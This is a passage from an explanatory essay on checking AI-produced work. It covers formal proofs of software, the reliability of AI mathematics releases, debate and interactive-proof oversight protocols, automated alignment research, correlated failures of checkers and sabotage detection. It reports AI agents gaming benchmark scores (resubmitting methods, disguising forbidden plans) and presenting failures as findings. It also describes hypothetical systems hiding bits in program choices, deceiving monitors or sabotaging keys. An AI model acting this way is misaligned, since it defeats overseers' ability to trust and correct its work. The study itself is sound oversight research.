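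### What the bank still has to trust

The specification is the part most likely to be wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

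An error rate of 22% after human review is high, but a reviewer has much less to read than the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement. The project's main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool picks out 14 whose meaning a person needs to check, and the checker verifies the rest.

The bank also has to trust the checker. In Lean, this is mainly a small program called the kernel, which rechecks every step of a proof, so an AI system can find the proof by any method, however unreliable. Dafny and Verus instead send the claims to be proved to an automatic solver and usually accept its answer without a separate proof, so their users have to trust a much larger program. Lean proofs that use certain shortcuts also require trusting the compiler.

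A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. The proof may also rely on assumptions about the processor. The bank can require that the key never affect which instructions the library runs or which memory addresses it uses. This closes the most common timing leaks, and programmers have proved this property for real cryptographic code. But the library could still leak the key if the processor takes longer to multiply some numbers than others.

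The proof may also assume that the operating system supplies unpredictable random numbers. It shows only that the library computes the published cipher, and nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are hard to break.

A hostile system also keeps some freedom, because many programs satisfy the same specification. If it can choose freely among $k$ acceptable programs, its choice can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or favour a weakness that the specification doesn't mention. One proposed defence is to require a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. This works for a question like "What are the prime factors of this number?", but every useful specification of a software library allows more than one program.

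### What a proof costs

Before AI systems could write proofs, proving software correct took too much work for nearly all projects. The best-known project that did it is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The work took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. If the bank's library has 10,000 lines, the proof alone would take nearly 13 person-years at the same rate.

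AI systems can now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often language models could do vericoding, which means writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The results on three collections of tasks were as follows:

| Task | Number of tasks | Best single model | At least one model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code and proof in Lean (FVAPPS) | 4,006 | 38.0% (GPT-5) | 41.8% |
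| Write code and proof in Verus (Verina) | 157 | 30.7% (GPT-5) | 46.8% |
| Write code and proof in Dafny (Verina) | 157 | 76.4% (GPT-5) | 87.3% |
| Complete the proof of an existing Dafny program (DafnyBench) | 782 | 89.2% (Claude Opus) | 96.8% |

On the Verina tasks, GPT-5 succeeded more than twice as often in Dafny as in Verus. This is probably because Dafny's solver finds more of the proof by itself, while Verus works with Rust, which has strict rules about memory. GPT-5's success rate fell to 68.8% in Dafny and 22.4% in Verus when a plain-language description of the task was added.

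The checker rejects the 62% of attempts that fail, so they waste computing time but do no harm. A 38% success rate would be terrible if the failures were delivered as finished work. The bank could keep trying, but the last column of the table suggests that this helps less than one might expect. Together, the nine models solved 47% of the Verus tasks, compared with the 89% expected if they had failed independently of each other. The models tend to fail on the same tasks, some of which may have specifications that no program can meet.

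These results come from 2025 and almost certainly understate what current systems can do. Formal mathematics gives some idea of the progress. By 2 October 2026, the best AI prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset, and two others had proved 34 and 33. The theorems are research results from a leading journal, although their human proofs were already in print.

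A model that succeeds on theorems will not necessarily succeed on a large program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes self-contained tasks, like those in the table, from work inside an existing project. In a project, the model has to use definitions and lemmas from many files and repair unfinished proofs without changing the trusted specification. The bank's library would be such a project, so success rates on short tasks are a poor guide to how much work its proof would take.

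### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than mathematicians could read. They were grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. The ten results OpenAI released in August each came with a Lean proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, roughly 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof.

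The risk in the rest became clear within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs.

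For results without a Lean proof, a reader has to estimate how likely an error is and how much it would matter. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It reports that OSVerify, an AI refereeing tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. That is some reassurance for a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for one who wants to reuse a step from its proof.

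Review by another AI system is a much weaker check than Lean. In another case from the same work, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof in which OSVerify had found a major error. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that this statement matches the one in the manuscript. One of OpenAI's manuscripts, *HyperbolicObstruction*, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from triangles and their edges. *LeanReviewBench* notes that the Lean version omits this requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. How much an omission matters depends on the condition's role in the theorem. Removing an assumption makes a theorem stronger, because it then covers more cases. But if the theorem claims that an object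 with certain properties exists, removing one of those properties makes it weaker.

A Lean file may also cover only part of what a family of manuscripts claims. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the families and initially labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result, but a closer look at two of these found only partial coverage. In five others, Lean covered only companion results. Some families also depend on other OpenAI papers, so an error can spread, as the sign error did. The counts are rough because the labels came from reading the files without compiling the proofs.

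Even a correct formal proof of the right theorem may not support the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a supposed proof containing the false factorisation of $p(x)$ above and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, which proved the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function $F$. The closest Lean result uses $m+5$:

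$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about $F$. The paper sums a series whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of frequency, while the Lean code sums one whose terms shrink as the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative of $F$.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who cites the paper's lemma is relying on something that no machine has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation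 of every mathematical text, much as Lahiri says of specifications, but people can still compare a single statement with its translation.

Mathematicians have since disagreed about the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who promotes Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered only seven notable, and only one had a Lean verification. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process of human understanding, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

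Outsiders could not check OpenAI's next big claim. On 26 October, the company announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. With a Lean proof, outsiders would have to read only the formal statement and its definitions to be confident of the theorem, because a computer could check the rest.

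### Guaranteed safe AI

A software library can meet its specification whatever happens outside the computer, but whether an action is safe depends on how the world responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

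For an AI system that controls an electrical grid, the world model could describe how current heats the power lines, and the specification could require that no line exceed its rated temperature. Before the system changes anything, the verifier would have to show that every line will stay within that limit for the next hour, for any demand within a stated range. Nobody has to predict demand exactly, as long as it falls within the range. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that could really happen and possibly some things that couldn't.

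Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this assurance, for much the same reasons that it cannot rule out a backdoor. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. As well as absolute proof, they accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier does more computation. But they require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which is hard outside a narrow setting.

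In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to this plan, although he likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs on random inputs. He argues, first, that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully reason about. Supporters largely agree, but reply that they want proofs about a system's outputs, relative to the world model, and don't need proofs about its parameters. This reply is convincing, because the bank can check the library without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

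His objection to the world model is harder to answer. He says the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ if the world model is sound, and there is a probability $\delta$ that the model is not sound. Then

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \leq \varepsilon + \delta$$

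If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the bound is about 1%. Better proofs reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time directly on what could go wrong and why.

Supporters reply that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where others can criticise them. A deliberately cautious model is also more likely to be sound than a precise one. They would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge. Critics answer that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee covered the world. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but not a good reason to leave out the monitor. However, the monitor only helps if trouble shows up early enough for the backup to recover, which is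 plausible for an overheating power line but much less so for a system that is deceiving its overseers.

The two sides disagree most about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticises this proposal because he thinks it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics argue that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body for years, using data on the body's initial state that nobody can collect. Supporters reply that a machine could check something narrower, such as whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make any sequence it could not clear. They accept that this would block some useful therapies. The narrower check is easier, but it still requires a reliable model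 of how proteins interact, and it leaves out other kinds of harm.

Critics also ask how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. A computer can check that two copies of a program are identical, but an inspector cannot easily confirm that every wire in a device matches its design. Supporters suggest using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular system, though they acknowledge that people would then have to trust that hardware.

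Supporters expected AI to make formal methods much less expensive. Critics accepted that it would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models of the world. So far, both have been right. The Lean results of 2026 show that AI systems can find proofs that would have taken experts a long time, but they do not show that anyone can write a sound model of a society or a human mind. Supporters want AI to help people with the modelling, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft. They would not let it write the model alone, since a hostile system could leave a gap that it could exploit.

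Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says this couldn't replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Verified programs won't match machine learning at everything it does well, and someone can turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Supporters of verification don't claim it can cover every system. They exclude chatbots, for instance, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. But they argue that securing the software behind power, water and communications would reduce the damage any hostile system could do, including an unverified one.

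The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, has backed this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared. Part of the programme has funded researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty and that people can read and revise together. This work addresses the right weakness, because the critics' case is strongest on world models. A working demonstration on a real system would persuade the critics more than further papers would, and some have asked for one.

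### Which work proofs can cover

A proof is most useful when the checker can examine the thing people care about. It can examine a program's source code, which is already a formal text, but it can only examine a description of a physical machine.

| Kind of work | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The code meets its specification for every input | The compiler, the hardware and anything the specification omits |
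| Mathematics | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended theorem |
| Chip designs | The design meets its specification | Whether the factory made that design |
| Communication protocols | An attacker with stated powers cannot break the protocol | Whether real attackers have other powers |
| Well-understood machinery, such as a power grid | The controller stays within safe limits if the world model is sound | Whether the world model is sound |

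The bank's library is among the best candidates for a proof. Its cipher has a published definition, the code is fairly short, and a mistake would be expensive. Firefox has included formally verified cryptographic code since 2017, before language models could help. If AI systems reduce the work of a proof to a few weeks of computing and review, the bank should require one. Its auditors would then spend their time on the specification, the key generation and the hardware.

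Research judgement mostly cannot be proved correct. If all 30 manuscripts that Buzzard looked at had come with Lean proofs, he would have known that 30 formal statements were true, but he would still have had to judge which seven were notable. Research on AI safety has the same problem. A checker can confirm that a theorem about honest AI systems follows from its assumptions, but we need evidence to judge whether those assumptions describe any system that people will build.

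Proving claims about effects on people is harder still. A company might want proof that an AI adviser will not manipulate its customers. That would require a formal definition of manipulation and a sound model of how customers respond to what they read, and nobody knows how to produce either. Under a sufficiently cautious model, almost any sentence could manipulate somebody, so the verifier would reject nearly everything the adviser wrote. For work like this, overseers need checkers that can weigh evidence and question arguments, even though such checkers can be wrong.

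## How far can automated checkers extend human judgement?

Even with a proof that its library meets the specification, the bank still has to judge whether the specification leaves anything out and whether an attacker could predict the keys. No proof settles these questions, and the bank's auditors may lack the time or skill to answer them alone. An automated checker (an AI system or program that judges another AI system's output) could help, but it also makes mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get reliable answers from checkers that nobody fully trusts.

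### Critics, debates and smaller questions

The simplest design adds a critic, a model that looks for faults in an answer and reports them to a human auditor, who then only has to judge whether each reported fault is real. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) recount in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues (2024), though, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept answers that were convincing and wrong. And if the critic finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the answer is sound or the critic missed a fault.

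In a debate, one model argues to the auditor that the library is safe and another argues that it has a security hole. They narrow the dispute until it depends on something the auditor can check, such as whether one line of code uses the key as a memory address. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a liar would find it hard to defend every step against an equally capable opponent. In their first experiment, two agents could see a handwritten digit and disagreed about what it was. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, who had to identify the digit from only four or six pixels.

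Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and AI judges were less accurate than with debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In one of these studies (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. These judges lacked information rather than ability, so the results are weaker evidence about a judge who could read everything but not understand it.

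The theory of debate assumes that one of the debaters is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that overseers most need help when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Even a truthful debater may lose to an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that the debater can't find.

A third design splits a question into parts that a person can check. The auditor might ask separately whether each function handles the key safely, then combine the answers. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2020 with judges who each saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if judges get each step right 95% of the time, they get every step of a 20-step argument right only 36% of the time.

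### Checking a few steps at random

Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs since the 1980s. In these proofs, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions it in a way that gives any false claim a known chance of failing, so the prover doesn't have to be honest. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person questioning a language model. In their example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that no speaker or room is double-booked.

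Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists all $J$ requirements that the schedule must meet, so that the model can't influence what gets checked. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If the requirement is that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, the model has to point to both, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails this check whatever the model says. The organiser ends the review and rejects the schedule after a single failure.

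A pass counts as evidence, and how much it counts depends on how easily a false claim could have passed. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check misses it with probability at most $q = 1 - 1/J$. The organiser may also misread an entry, so let $c$ be a lower bound on the probability that they carry out a check correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, and a false claim then passes with probability at most

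$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$ after each pass. They accept the claim once the value reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of false acceptance they will tolerate, and reject it if they run out of rounds first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far. If $\delta$ is 5%, the organiser accepts a claim only when the evidence value reaches 20. For a false claim, the average evidence value never rises above 1, so the value reaches 20 at most one time in twenty. The proof assumes that the claim is definitely true or false and that the bounds $q$ and $c$ are correct. The bound on human error has to hold whatever the model says, which is a demanding requirement for a person facing a persuasive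 system.

For a long list with a single hidden fault, the guarantee saves no work. With 100 requirements and a 5% risk, an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 299 passes. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and leave no risk.

The method becomes efficient when a false claim has to fail a large share of the possible checks. A classic example is Freivalds' test of whether $AB = C$ for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the comparison fails at least half the time, so five passes reduce the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3%. If the verifier does each comparison correctly only 90% of the time, reducing that risk to 5% takes six passes. But the verifier then gets all six comparisons right only 53%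 of the time, so the test can guarantee no more than a 53% chance of accepting a correct product.

Guan and colleagues find a similar advantage in tasks that depend on many separate judgements. They treat the task as a long computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, which could be a human expert, and assume that the result would stay the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers changed. The AI system records the answers it claims the oracle would give and proves that the result follows from them. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these answers must be wrong, so the overseer will probably find an error by checking a small random sample against the real oracle. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a wrong result would pass nine such checks less than 5% of the time, however long the computation was.

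The system might still try to change its recorded answers to suit each question. To prevent this, the overseer saves the system's state after the system records its answers and restores that state before each question, so no reply can depend on the other questions. This is the rewinding in the paper's title. It works only if the overseer controls the machine and the system has nowhere else to store information.

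In the experiment, the oracle was an image classifier that labels a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computation was a majority vote over up to 67 million of these classifications. The verifier queried the classifier about 76 times and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as counting the votes directly. Guan and colleagues selected the 50 images partly because their votes were robust.

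The bank's question isn't robust, because a single hole makes the library unsafe. In an audit of 10,000 separate judgements, changing one can change the verdict, so the overseer would have to check nearly all of them. The protocol also assumes that the oracle's answers are correct. If the oracle is an expert with a systematic blind spot, the overseer can follow the protocol perfectly and still repeat the expert's mistake.

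### What happens when AI systems do the research

Research is a hard test for automated checkers because people often disagree about whether a result is any good. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve. If so, the limited progress is only weak evidence against the methods, but the team also lacks good tasks for testing them.

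Leike still expects AI systems to do much of alignment research soon, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score before trying again.

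The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two and none on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and they hid one benchmark from the agents to see whether the gains carried over to it.

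For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always in Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the automated researchers. The 85% figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it.

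In a smaller trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for using weaker models to align stronger ones, but the corrections targeted the same kind of audit that was used to test the model.

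Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of these became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. But Opus 4.8 also approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that it could detect in its own work.

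The same model did much worse on questions that came without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an Opus 4.8 agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers and rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

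The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on the more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

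One of the agents' AI reviewers was a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. But it listed the serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also gave too much weight to an outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

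Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test of accuracy would have to include good papers too. Two papers is also a tiny sample, and the human graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

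The two studies set different standards, since beating an untrained model is easier than writing a good conference paper. Even so, the results most likely differ because Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within an hour whether an idea had worked, while the NeurIPS agents had to judge that for themselves and did so badly.

### Why reviewers may miss the errors that matter

Bowkis and colleagues worry about bad research that looks sound, since bad research does little harm if reviewers recognise it as bad. In their scenario, each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new generation and uses it to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing this research are not scheming, and argue that the estimate could still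 be badly wrong.

Their first premise is that human judgement errs systematically on some of the tasks involved. Testing a powerful system directly is too dangerous, so someone has to judge from safer tests, such as questions about honesty, how it would behave when the stakes are real. Scientists have often made such judgements badly, but in fields like physics later experiments corrected them. A developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

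The second premise is that optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Training agents on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model's work contains 90 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 10 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers miss nine of each kind, or 18% of the total. If training then removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, nine of each remain. Reviewers miss nine of those 18, so their miss rate rises from 18% to 50%.

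In this example, training has still halved the number of missed errors. The premise therefore shows that a reviewer's past record is a poor guide to how many errors remain, not that training on approval makes research worse overall. For the research to get worse, something else would also have to happen, such as training making false arguments more convincing or agents moving on to harder questions that people judge less well. Bowkis and colleagues expect both. They also expect mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and that a reviewer might not look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

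The third premise is that related models share mistakes, because they share training data, training methods and often the same weights. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is not scheming, and each would miss scheming 20% of the time. If the papers were independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats every paper, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. An assessor who doesn't notice the shared theory will be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty is correct.

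Debate and decomposition don't yet solve this problem. In a standard debate, the claim follows logically from its parts, so the judge can settle it by checking one disputed part. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities, and someone has to estimate how much those probabilities depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues know of no protocol that handles this well.

The three premises support the conclusion that errors *could* survive careful review, but they don't establish how often. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The third premise matters less if safety decisions can rest on a few decisive experiments, since assessors would then have less evidence to combine. Assessors could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice.

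### When checkers fail together

The same problem arises when the bank runs a second checker because it doesn't fully trust the first. Suppose that each checker misses a bad output with probability $p$ and that their misses have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same outputs. The probability that both miss is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

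If each checker misses 10% of bad outputs ($p = 0.1$), two independent checkers jointly miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they jointly miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%, so the bank would accept 55 of every 1,000 bad outputs instead of 10. The second checker catches only 45% of what the first one missed, rather than the 90% it would catch if the two were independent.

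More checkers of the same kind hardly help. In the simplest model of this correlation, all the checkers reach the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers will never bring the bank's risk below 5%. If the bank assumes that five checkers are independent, it will underestimate that risk by a factor of 5,000.

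A checker may also share weaknesses with the system that produced the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how this could affect an economy in which firms can check work with human experts or with AI. As computing power grows, AI checking becomes cheaper, so firms check more of their work and the share counted as verified does not fall. But the checker misses the errors it has in common with the system that did the work, so the work can drift away from what people want while firms' own figures look fine. The paper assumes that this effect is large and does not measure it, but the mechanism is plausible.

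### Making the mistakes less alike

An overseer can use checkers from different model families, since different data and training should make their errors less correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the two checkers above would both miss 1.9% of bad outputs. This approach has had some success, as when OSVerify caught a fatal error that three reviews by OpenAI's systems had missed. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, which come from different companies, failed at open-ended research in nearly the same ways. Developers train on much of the same text, so the correlation between families is probably well above zero.

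An overseer can measure the correlation between checkers' misses. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. If the overseer also records which errors each checker misses, they can find the best pair, which may not be the two most accurate checkers. If the first checker misses 10% of bad outputs, adding a second that independently misses 20% lowers the joint miss rate to 2%, while adding one that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it only to 5.5%. The hidden errors have to resemble natural ones, however, and nobody has a list of errors that every reviewer misses.

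Leike proposes asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. Replication is good at catching results that are due to chance, and it would expose the agents in Chen and colleagues' study that resubmitted the same method until they got a lucky score. It is much less good at catching errors that come from a shared assumption, because if one copy of a model misreads what an experiment shows, the other copies probably will too. Replication would be more informative if a different model, or a person, designed the new experiment without seeing the original.

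Leike's other suggestion, which has the best evidence behind it, is to choose research targets with measurable outcomes. The evidence includes the study of ten alignment failures and an April 2026 report from Anthropic that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Where no measure exists, Leike would write a rubric, have agents optimise against it, and refine it until it was hard to cheat.

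Choosing such targets doesn't remove fuzzy judgement from the work. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that even an agent writing routine code makes dozens of judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, too many for anyone to check them all. Someone also has to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that gains from optimising against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, and they warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

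Automated auditing, which Leike calls his team's best measure of alignment, has already missed a serious problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should detect the behaviour if it recurs, but Anthropic knew to write them only because the incidents had happened.

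## What can interpretability reveal about sabotage?

Suppose the bank's library passes every test, comes with a valid proof, and gets through two automated checkers and a human audit. The AI system that wrote it could still have deliberately made the keys predictable, in a part of the code that the specification doesn't cover. That would be sabotage, meaning deliberately bad work that an AI system presents as good. After running every check of the output that it can afford, the bank could still have someone examine the model that wrote the code. If the model sabotaged the keys, its computation probably represented the weakness somewhere. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does, might reveal that representation.

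### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), describes this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond using many sensors and machines. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its video would look as good as a video of the real diamond.

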